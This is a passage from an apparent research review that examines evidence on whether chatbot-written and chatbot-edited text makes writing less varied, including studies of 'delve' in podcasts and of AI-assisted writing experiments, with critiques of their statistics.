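The size of these changes is unclear. The paper describes time in months, but a change of 0.0022 a month would take over 50 years to match Patch's immediate drop. The numbers make more sense as daily changes in a standardised series. If they are, the change of slope would lower Reddit's variance over two years by about 1.5 standard deviations of its monthly figures.

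### Whether AI text predicts the decline

The researchers next asked whether the share of AI text in one month helps to predict variance in later months. They estimated that share with Binoculars, a program that flags text whose wording is unusually predictable to language models. They then ran a Granger test, which compares a forecast of variance *y* from its own past with a forecast that also uses the past AI share *x*:

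$$y_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{L} b_k\,y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} c_k\,x_{t-k} + e_t$$

If the *c*s improve the forecast by more than would be expected by chance, *x* is said to "Granger-cause" *y*. Despite the name, this tests prediction rather than causation, and a third factor that affects both series at different times can produce a positive result.

The AI share helped predict variance for the abstracts with *L* = 5 months of history (*p* = 0.036) and for Reddit with *L* = 20 (*p* = 0.002), but not for Patch with *L* = 20 (*p* = 0.11).

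The Reddit result is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. With 20 months of history, the equation has 41 coefficients, and only 62 months were available to estimate them, which leaves 21 degrees of freedom. The Patch test had only eight, so its null result is very weak evidence. ChatGPT also did not exist for 59 of the 83 months of Reddit data, and most of the stories flagged in those months were probably false alarms. Finally, a significant result alone does not show whether more AI text was followed by less variety or more.

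The paper suggests that Reddit needed the longer history because its users adopted AI more slowly than scientists did. But an equation with 20 months of history includes every delay from 1 to 20 months, so it isn't evidence of a long delay.

### Polishing texts from before ChatGPT

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about causes. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The main results cover two of the instructions, giving 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. Variance fell significantly in ten of them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 21% to 50% for the significant falls, although one in the main results is 18%. The fall was not significant when Gemini rephrased stories, and variance rose by 23% when Llama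 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

These models usually make texts more alike in complexity, though newer ones may differ. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier research tested particular models at one point in time, and that more capable models could write more distinctively.

The researchers also argue that the rewrites kept the originals' meaning, because 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But a rewrite can score high and still lose a claim. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of stories by hand, rating their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. Even a perfect result on 20 pairs could not rule out notable changes in up to about 14% of rewrites. They compared no abstracts by hand, although one missing qualification in an abstract can change the finding. In fiction, details are also part of the content.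 One "concise" rewrite of a scene about a prisoner strapped to a chair leaves out that the straps are leather and that they hold the prisoner's wrists and legs.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* comes to the opposite conclusion about meaning. It uses 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with feedback from an expert and a revision by the student. The researchers gave three newer models the same first drafts and feedback. The students' revisions changed the essays a little and in many different ways, while the models' revisions changed them more and all in much the same way, even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready. A model asked to correct the grammar reversed the comparison and deleted the "perhaps".

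Both papers measure meaning by converting texts into lists of numbers, but *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* measured only how far each text moved from its original. Texts can stay close to their originals and still all move in the same direction. The numbers also reflect style, so they may change when an essay loses every "I" and "my", even if it keeps all its claims. The reversed sentence is better evidence than either paper's scores. It shows that a light edit can change content, but not how often that happens.

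The same paper describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A lottery gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

### Clues to the author

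A fall in variety matters partly because style carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to predict authors' traits from speeches in Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news stories, then tested them on AI-polished versions of the texts. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.66 to 0.59 for party and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group. Random guessing scores about 0.49 and 0.24. The programs more often misattributed polished texts to older people, men and Democrats.

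However, the programs had been trained only on the original texts. If polishing replaces one clue with another, a program trained on polished texts might recover some of the lost accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that existing tools do worse on polished text, but it is weaker evidence that the information is gone.

The researchers also looked at individual clues, and some of the losses are slight. They list the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that rewriting weakened, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer significant. The link between gender and words for negative emotions weakened more clearly, from *d* = 0.25 to 0.09.

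### How copied text lowers variety

Suppose nobody's own writing has changed at all, but a share *f* of the texts on a site now comes from a chatbot. Let the human texts have variance σₕ² and the chatbot's texts σₐ², and let Δ be the difference between their averages. The variance of the whole collection is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = (1-f)\,\sigma_h^2 + f\,\sigma_a^2 + f(1-f)\,\Delta^2$$

The first two terms average the variance within each kind of text, and the last adds the variance from the gap between them. If *f* = 0.3, σₕ² = 1, σₐ² = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5, the total is 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90. Variety has fallen by 10% even though people's own writing has not changed.

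The rewriting experiment makes these values plausible, since polishing mostly cut variance by a fifth to a half. Either pasted AI text or the kind of gradual convergence that Thejaswi and colleagues modelled would be expected to produce a site-wide decline, so the trend alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The total can also rise. If Δ is 1 instead of 0.5, it comes to 1.06. The collection is more varied because it now contains two distinct kinds of text, even though the chatbot's texts are only half as varied as the human ones. A researcher could easily miss homogenization on a site where AI text is common but unlike the other text there.

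The formula provides a test of whether mixing alone could explain a fall in variance. The last two terms can't be negative, so mixing can't reduce variance by a larger proportion than *f*. If 10% of texts come from a chatbot and variance has fallen by 20%, something else has also changed, perhaps people's own writing or who posts. The test requires a good estimate of *f*, which must include texts written partly with AI, and detectors are less reliable on these.

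Discarding every text that a detector flags would leave mostly the writers whose style had changed least. Detectors work by recognising a style, so they are likely to flag the unaided writing of somebody who has picked up that style from two years of reading chatbot prose. Researchers can avoid text copied from a chatbot by recording unscripted speech, or by asking people to write without the tool.

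### Signs of AI across the web

AI text is now common enough online for its mixing with human text to matter. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing. That snapshot includes many old pages, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they may not be typical.

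Features that people associate with chatbots also became more common on the dated pages. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em-dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Words typical of AI, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Bestvater and colleagues report that the use of "not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled since 2023. Measured from the second half of that year, it rose by only about a quarter. The earliest figures are probably based on few pages, because little dated text could have appeared so soon after the launch. The evidence for a rise in em-dashes is stronger, and most of that rise came after 2024, when the words typical of chatbots had almost stopped spreading. Successive models with different styles could easily produce that sequence.

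The em-dash figure could have doubled without any change in how people write. If human pages still averaged 5.8 em-dashes per 10,000 words, and AI pages were equally long and made up 35% of the total, the AI pages would need to average only about 21 to raise the overall average to 11.2.

The detector also makes mistakes. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. That error is small compared with 10%, but large for .edu and .gov sites, where the share is still only about 1%. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through a second detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. High agreement is easy to reach when most pages are plainly human, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, each did not flag roughly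 a third of the pages the other flagged. The overall trend can hold despite that much disagreement, but it would seriously weaken a study that sorts individual writers into AI users and non-users.

### Forty-four years of one conference

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The papers go back to 1982, which helps to show what was already changing. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a measure of varied vocabulary rose by 19%, and sentence length varied as much as before. The researchers conclude that their results contradict the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

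The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both of those measures describe variety within a paper, not between papers. Sourati and colleagues also found that average complexity rose while the differences between texts shrank.

One of the CHI measures compares papers with one another. It is the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two of 25 papers taken from each year. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was presumably most common. The rise began with the 2021 papers, which authors submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. This pattern is poor evidence for homogenization by chatbots, at least in the phrases that scientists share.

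Kosch and colleagues also estimated from the data the year in which each trend broke, instead of fixing it at ChatGPT's launch. The best-fitting year was 2021 for long words and 2022 for average word length. If they had fixed the break at November 2022, they might have attributed to ChatGPT a change that began earlier. There are other possible causes. CHI dropped its page limits in 2021, and the number of papers rose from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors. The study did not follow individual authors, so some of the change could be due to a different mix of authors.

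The researchers found that an early version of the phrase count had wrongly shown papers becoming less alike because it counted the publisher's permission notice as shared prose. The notice was in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 but in only 6% of papers the year before.

The rate of "delve" is weak evidence of whether authors had changed their own habits. It rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think the most likely reason for the fall is that newer models stopped producing the word. If so, authors kept almost none of the habit once the software stopped supplying it. Authors may also have avoided the word on purpose, as podcast speakers may have done. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23, which could mean either that authors kept the habit or that models still produce the word often.

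### Writing with a model's suggestions

Published text doesn't show which words came from a person and which from a model, but experiments can record this. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays and logged every keystroke. Each writer worked without a model, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

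Essays on the same topic resembled one another about 8% more when people wrote with InstructGPT than when they wrote alone. GPT-3 made no significant difference, although it also supplied about a third of the text. Both models are long obsolete, but InstructGPT is closer to today's chatbots because it also learned from human feedback. The keystroke logs show that the extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied and that the parts people typed themselves were unaffected, so the mixture formula also applies within single essays.

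Keystroke data may understate a model's influence, because people can take up a suggestion in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,291 sessions in which a model offered suggestions that reflected a fixed opinion about social media. Topics from the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final text, even after allowing for the words people had accepted directly. In interviews, writers said they felt in full control. The study measured influence on ideas and did not test whether tone or rhythm spreads in the same way. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that story ideas from a language model improved individual stories but made the stories less diverse as a group.

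The direction of convergence may matter as much as its size. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and composed an email to their boss. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The Indians who received suggestions wrote more like the Americans. Part of the change was in content, such as a shift towards Western foods, and part was in style, as they also began to describe their own festivals as an outsider might. The Americans had less far to move, so averaging over everyone would have understated the effect on the Indians.

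The final texts in this experiment still contain the model's words. The researchers did not ask the participants to write another email the next day with the suggestions switched off.

### Taking the assistant away

Few studies take that next step. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is one that does. In it, 61 students did two creative tasks a day for a week. They listed unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes, and they proposed new features for a product. No one used ChatGPT on the first and last days. On the days between, 31 students used it and 30 did not. A month after the experiment, all the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

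The researchers scored how alike the answers within each group were, with 1 as the maximum. On the list task, the results were:

| When | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, both groups unaided | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, both groups unaided | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, both groups unaided | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT group's ideas stayed more alike even though the group lost its advantage in creativity. If they are right, close to half of the gap seen on the ChatGPT days remained at the end, which would be a remarkably large share after five sessions.

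There are good reasons to doubt this finding. The gap between the two groups doubled between day 7 and day 30, when the experiment provided no ChatGPT, whereas a fading effect should have shrunk. Each day had a different object, such as a sponge, so some of the change may come from how many obvious uses each object has. On another of the paper's measures, the area over which a group's answers spread on a map of meanings, the two groups were identical on day 7. The reported *p*-values of 0.001 or less may also be too small, because similarity is measured between pairs of people, and the 465 pairs that 31 people form provide far fewer than 465 independent pieces of evidence. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT in their own time.

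The result also concerns ideas more than style, since two students who both suggest scrubbing a pan have had the same idea even if they word it differently. A count of shared strings of characters was also higher in the ChatGPT group on day 30 (2.34 against 1.45). That count is closer to a measure of wording, but people who have the same idea tend to use the same words for it.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, caused much more debate. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them, and some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided. The lingering effects come from the last session, which had only 18 participants, according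 to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A comparison of two groups of nine can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about *d* = 1.3 or more. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Weaker connectivity also doesn't show that style changed, since someone could be less engaged in writing an essay and still write it in their usual voice.

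Small samples make changes in variety even harder to detect than changes in averages. If scores follow a bell curve and each person writes one text, a trial needs about 2,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in variance. With 30 per group, the variance would have to fall by nearly two-thirds for the same chance of detection. Collecting several texts from each person would help somewhat. The current evidence that people keep writing alike after they stop using the assistant comes from a few dozen students listing uses for objects, and it is too weak to establish the effect.

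### When uniformity helps

Some of the variety in human writing is useless. An engineer who writes a report on a bridge in a second language may use phrasing that slows the reader down and has nothing to do with the bridge's design. If a chatbot removes such differences, the report improves, and the variance across a collection of such reports falls. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, worry about homogenization in general but accept that AI help can make formal communication more efficient and more positive in tone.

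The people with the most to gain from writing suggestions may benefit less than others. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans benefited more. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that Indian writers had to put in more effort to get a similar benefit. Nearly all of them spoke English, so the experiment did not test people who struggle with the language, for whom the balance of effort and benefit could be quite different.

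Removing clues about who wrote a text can also protect people. If a recruiter can no longer guess an applicant's age or background from a cover letter, there is less opportunity to discriminate. But the same loss would make it harder for a doctor to detect signs of depression in a patient's writing. It could also hurt the applicant if the lost clues had made the letter sound sincere. *PAUSE* describes an earlier study in which AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients who suspected AI trusted the sender less.

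## Changes in unscripted speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of how people use language unaided than almost any text written since 2022. A podcast guest asked an unexpected question has perhaps a second to start answering, which leaves no time to consult ChatGPT.

Yakura and colleagues first looked at 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that "delve" became more common after ChatGPT's release. But speakers often write their talks beforehand and may have used a chatbot to do so. The same doubt applies to *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 1,000 machine-learning conference presentations with written papers and found that "significant" had become more common in both. Yakura and colleagues therefore turned to podcasts, which contain far more spontaneous conversation.

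### Choosing the words and the podcasts

To identify the words that ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues had GPT models "polish", "improve" or "rephrase" scientific abstracts that people had written. They then compared the share of originals containing each word with the share of edited versions containing it. The "GPT score" of a word is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

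If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds are about 25 times higher after editing and its score is 3.2. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4.

The researchers collected about 1.4 million English podcast episodes, published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept only those in which at least two people took turns speaking. Some dialogue is scripted too, so three people listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on fillers, repetitions, corrections and hesitations. A program trained on these ratings then judged the remaining episodes, with an accuracy of about 90%. 824,634 episodes passed, totaling 737,083 hours of audio.

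They also transcribed every episode with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription program, and a rise like that could easily be mistaken for a change in speech. They used a language model to check the meaning of each use of the high-scoring words, so that a mention of Taylor Swift did not count as the adjective "swift".

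### A counterfactual for each word

Comparing a word's use before and after ChatGPT would be misleading if the word was already becoming more common. The synthetic control method estimates how common the word would have become without ChatGPT by combining other words, called donors, whose earlier use matches that of the word being studied. The table shows an invented example, in uses per 1,000 episodes, with ChatGPT arriving at the end of 2022.

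| Word | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word of interest | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Donor A | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Donor B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half A, half B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Neither donor resembles the word of interest, but their average matches it exactly until 2022. The average then predicts 16 uses in 2023. The actual figure is 20, so the estimated effect is 25%, whereas a comparison with 2022 would have given 43%. In general, the control is a weighted average of the donors,

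$$\hat y_t = \sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

and a program picks the weights *w* that best reproduce the word's history before the release.

Yakura and colleagues used six years of history. They took donor words only from the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores closest to zero, and excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the word being studied. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, 82% of the weight went to "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". These words have little to do with delving, but their combined use had followed much the same path as the use of "delve".

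According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, the 2025 version of the study instead used synonyms as controls, such as "examine" and "explore" for "delve". The newer choice is better because synonym controls exaggerate the change. If people start saying "delve" where they used to say "explore", use of "explore" falls as use of "delve" rises.

The researchers then ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They repeated the procedure for each of 100 donor words and measured how much worse each control fitted after the release than before it. The fit worsened more for "delve" than for any of the donor words, which gives a *p*-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

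They also pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and checked whether the use of words it uses unusually often accelerated over the following 18 months. On average they found almost no acceleration, but they found a clear one at the real date. This is weaker evidence than 28 separate tests would be, because the 18-month periods overlap and together cover less than four years. The estimated acceleration was largest when the assumed date was September 2023, ten months after the release. That fits gradual adoption of ChatGPT, but it dates the change less precisely than a jump at the release would have.

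### Which words became more common

The table gives the difference between actual and counterfactual use of "delve", with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Yakura and colleagues measured use as the share of episodes that contain the word.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
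| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample from all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise in "delve" was clear in science and technology podcasts, less certain in education and business, and undetectable in sports and in the general sample. One would expect this pattern if the word spread first among people who read a lot of AI-edited text. It also means there is no good evidence that the word ever became more common in podcasts as a whole.

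Other words besides "delve" also rose in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their counterfactuals in the first 18 months. The rise was credible for 13 of them, meaning the 95% interval for the change in trend excluded zero. The other eight words fell, two of them credibly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become noticeably rarer.

Yakura and colleagues report that the 36 words reached a median peak about 50% above the counterfactual, but this figure takes each word at its highest point and can overstate the typical change. The average change in trend was 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7% a year, which is about 11% over 18 months. Randomly reshuffling the scores among words gave more than 3% a year only about one time in twenty, so the average is unlikely to be due to chance.

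"Underscore" was an exception. It had the second-highest GPT score, yet it was one of the two words whose use credibly fell in the podcasts. Its use rose in writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "underscores" in 0.8% of articles from the journal publisher MDPI in 2021 and in 22.8% in 2025. Using written papers to predict the change in speech would have given the wrong direction for this word.

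### The rise and fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. By May 2026 it had fallen below its counterfactual in all five groups of podcasts, although the evidence is reasonably clear only in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their counterfactuals. Axios still listed "delve" that month among words becoming more common in conversation.

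One explanation is that people began to avoid "delve" because it made them sound like a chatbot. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites posts about the word on X from 30 March and 1 April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that it began to disappear from arXiv abstracts that April. They think its bad reputation was the main cause, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May and a new model would have taken longer to have an effect. The use of "significant", which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising.

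The other explanation is that the models changed. In Yakura and colleagues' tests on abstracts, editing with GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The figure was about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 uses the word less than human authors do. The timing doesn't rule this explanation out as firmly as Geng and Trotta suggest, because the version of GPT-4 Turbo tested dates from 9 April 2024. However, free ChatGPT users mostly had GPT-3.5 until May.

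The speech data in the table above give some support to the idea that people are avoiding "delve". Between the two periods, its use relative to the counterfactual fell by 41% in science and technology podcasts, from 1.44 to 0.85. It fell by 33% to 47% in the other groups, including sports, where it had not risen. If people had only been losing a habit that the models no longer reinforced, use in sports podcasts would have changed little. GPT-5's slight tendency not to use "delve" is also unlikely to have pushed speakers below the counterfactual, because other words that GPT models tend not to use did not become rarer in speech. But the intervals are wide, and a counterfactual based on the years up to 2022 becomes less reliable as time passes.

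Whatever the cause, the fall shows the risk of extrapolating a trend. Had "delve" kept growing as fast as it did up to early 2024, science and technology podcasters would have used it about two and a half times as much as the counterfactual by early 2026, but they probably used it less. A model in which every exposure adds the same small amount cannot produce such a reversal, however low retention is.

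The words whose use stayed high are better evidence of a lasting effect. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier models favoured. If "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" are among them, speakers have kept using them even as ChatGPT uses them less, though other companies' chatbots may still supply them. The evidence is also stronger for some of these words than for others. In the first 18 months after the release, the average squared error of the control was 4.0 times its earlier level for "showcase", 3.2 times for "boast" and only 1.4 times for "meticulous". Some increase is normal, because a control fits the years it was built on better than later ones.

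### The same podcasts before and after

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) used far less data but compared the same shows over time. The researchers collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, totaling 22.1 million words, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each show. They started with 34 words that earlier work had associated with AI, found 20 of them in the podcasts, and compared those with 87 synonyms.

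Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". Six became less common, two of them significantly: "realm" and "crucial". Among the synonyms, 42 became more common and 45 became less common.

Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in Yakura and colleagues' study, but the increase was not statistically significant. The reported rates imply only about 32 uses before 2022 and 50 after, so a real rise of this size could easily fail to reach significance. Use of "boast" more than doubled, but only from about nine uses to 23.

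The two studies' results differ for other words. "Crucial" and "groundbreaking" rose relative to their counterfactuals in the larger study, but fell by 25% and 41% in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied. Both results could be right if the words were already in decline and ChatGPT slowed the fall. It is at least as likely that 17 shows are too few to measure individual words reliably.

The overall rise in the 20 words is also less certain than the paper suggests. Its table implies a weighted average rise of about 16%, for which it reports a *p*-value below 0.001. The calculation seems to combine an average in base-2 logarithms with a standard error for natural logarithms. With natural logarithms throughout, *p* is about 0.01. Even that value depends on treating every use of a word as independent, although one guest can repeat a word like "surpass" several times in an hour.

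Some of the rise could come from changes in topic. Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. "Surpass" may have risen for a similar reason, since people often discuss whether AI will surpass them. The share of words from Lex Fridman's show also grew from about 21% to 31%, because his later episodes were longer. The words he and his guests favor therefore count for more in the later period.

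Anderson and colleagues are more cautious about the cause than Yakura and colleagues. They note that many words now associated with AI were already spreading before ChatGPT, so language models may have picked up a trend and amplified it. They write that "there is no counterfactual". A synthetic control attempts to supply one. It works well for words that were rising steadily, but it can't account for a word that was about to become popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Such a coincidence could easily explain the rise of one word, but it is a less convincing explanation for 28 of the 36 words most characteristic of GPT models.

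### Other ways to explain the rise

A synthetic control assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. The method understates ChatGPT's effect on "delve" if ChatGPT also made the donor words more common, and overstates it if words like "delve" crowded them out. Yakura and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such effects, but argue that the gap would still show people moving towards words ChatGPT favours relative to words it treats neutrally. That is reasonable, but the 44% would then measure a relative shift.

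More troublingly, some of the speech may have been scripted. The program that judged spontaneity analyzed only about 12 minutes from the middle of each episode, while the word counts appear to cover whole episodes, which last 54 minutes on average. If a host read an introduction drafted by ChatGPT, such as "Today we delve into the science of sleep", and then chatted freely for an hour, the episode would be classified as spontaneous, and that single use would be enough to count it as containing "delve". If such introductions were common, they could explain part of the rise in the word's use, and part of the fall once newer models stopped writing it. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would be a simple check.

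The picture-game experiment makes a real change in vocabulary more plausible, because participants kept using the chatbot's words in unscripted spoken descriptions. It does not show that podcasters did the same.

The rise could also reflect a change in who is speaking. The podcast sample contains 38,294 shows, half of them with five episodes or fewer, and the researchers did not follow individual speakers. People who like formal words may have started more podcasts after 2022. A few heavy users can't explain the rise, because leaving out the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most barely changed it. Anderson and colleagues used a fixed set of shows, which controls for new podcasts but not for new guests.

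Speakers may also have learned the words from other people. According to Fortune (2025), the linguist Emily Bender thinks people who don't use AI can end up repeating its language because so much online text and email now comes from it. This spillover, which also appeared in the network simulation, is a problem only for the claim that people learned the words by talking to a chatbot. Neither podcast study recorded which speakers used chatbots.

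All the speakers were also talking in English to an audience. Podcasters probably care more than most people about sounding articulate, so they might be quicker both to adopt an impressive word and to drop it once listeners laugh at it. Everyday conversation could be changing more slowly or not at all.

### What word counts leave out

These studies measure individual words, which are much easier to count than warmth, hedging, rhythm or length. Schneier and Palmer (2026) argue in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* that chatbots' confident and flattering manner matters as well as their vocabulary, but their essay contains no measurements.

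To measure hedging in podcasts, researchers would need to count hedges per thousand words. The share of episodes containing a word was a useful measure for "delve", but the share containing a hedge could hardly rise, because nearly every hour-long conversation must already include "maybe" or "probably". Kosch and colleagues counted hedges and boosters (words that express certainty) in conference papers, and similar counts should be possible with podcast transcripts.

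Researchers can already measure some other features of conversation. *VIP-MINGLE* (2026), a study of group conversations unrelated to AI, measured grammatical complexity, vocabulary variety and word predictability from transcripts. People used more complex grammar in person than on video calls. Measuring rhythm would also require the original audio, because transcription software may leave out hesitations and can only estimate where sentences end.

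A few recent studies measure how people sound when they talk to machines. For *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 groups of adults and 10 families. Each group or family talked for 8 to 12 minutes with an animated alien whose lines a hidden operator selected. Within each round of conversation, the adults matched one another's pitch, loudness and emotional tone, but nobody measurably matched the alien's. Over the whole session, the children became more like the alien on a computer measure that mainly reflects meaning, and less like it in loudness. The alien asked the questions, so the machine and the people had different roles, as in the map task with the friendly and direct chatbots. The study also didn't test how anyone spoke afterwards.

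Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, review earlier experiments in which people adapted their pitch, loudness or speaking rate to a machine. They regard this short-term adjustment as established, but say most studies have not tested whether people's ordinary speech changes after repeated exposure.

The longest recordings come from *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), which followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months, usually 600 to 850 times a month. The study classified the person's requests as two-word phrases, short phrases or full sentences, and analysed the sound of the recordings. The person had to repeat requests less often over time, which suggests that they learned what Alexa could recognise. But the recordings contain only speech to the device, and the person may have learned to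 give it clear commands without talking any differently to their family.

Even word counts may become less useful. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, told Scientific American that language models' vocabulary will become harder to distinguish from people's as the models mature, and GPT-5's more ordinary word choices support that. Yakura and colleagues could track "delve" because the word was fairly rare and a single model that greatly overused it dominated the market for about 18 months. Warmth and hedging were common in speech long before chatbots, and companies now change their chatbots' manner at different times, so a gradual shift in either would be much harder to date and to connect to a particular model.

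## Designs for measuring effects over a year or more

A trial of a slow effect has to keep people on different chatbot styles for a year or more, then measure how they write and talk without a chatbot's help. No published trial appears to have done both. But companies have run advertising experiments of that length, and researchers have tried most of the other parts separately.

### Randomising the default style

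A provider could randomly give half of consenting users a warm default style and half a curt one, and keep everyone in the same group for at least a year. The closest precedent lasted only 18 days. In December 2025, Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one. Both personas used the same model with different system prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, found that people with the warm persona had 24% more exchanges and started 8% more sessions. The effect on sessions rose from 3% in the first six days to 25% in the next six and 30% in the last six, although the evidence for that growth is weak.

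The experiment measured how much people used the chatbot, not how they wrote elsewhere. People averaged only 1.7 sessions, so a new user may get little exposure. Researchers can't solve this by analysing only the people who became frequent users, because the warm persona increased use. They could instead give everybody the same neutral style for a month, then randomise only those who had used the chatbot on at least ten days. The Agnes prompts also differed in how the chatbot steered conversations and handled conflict, so the replies probably differed in content.

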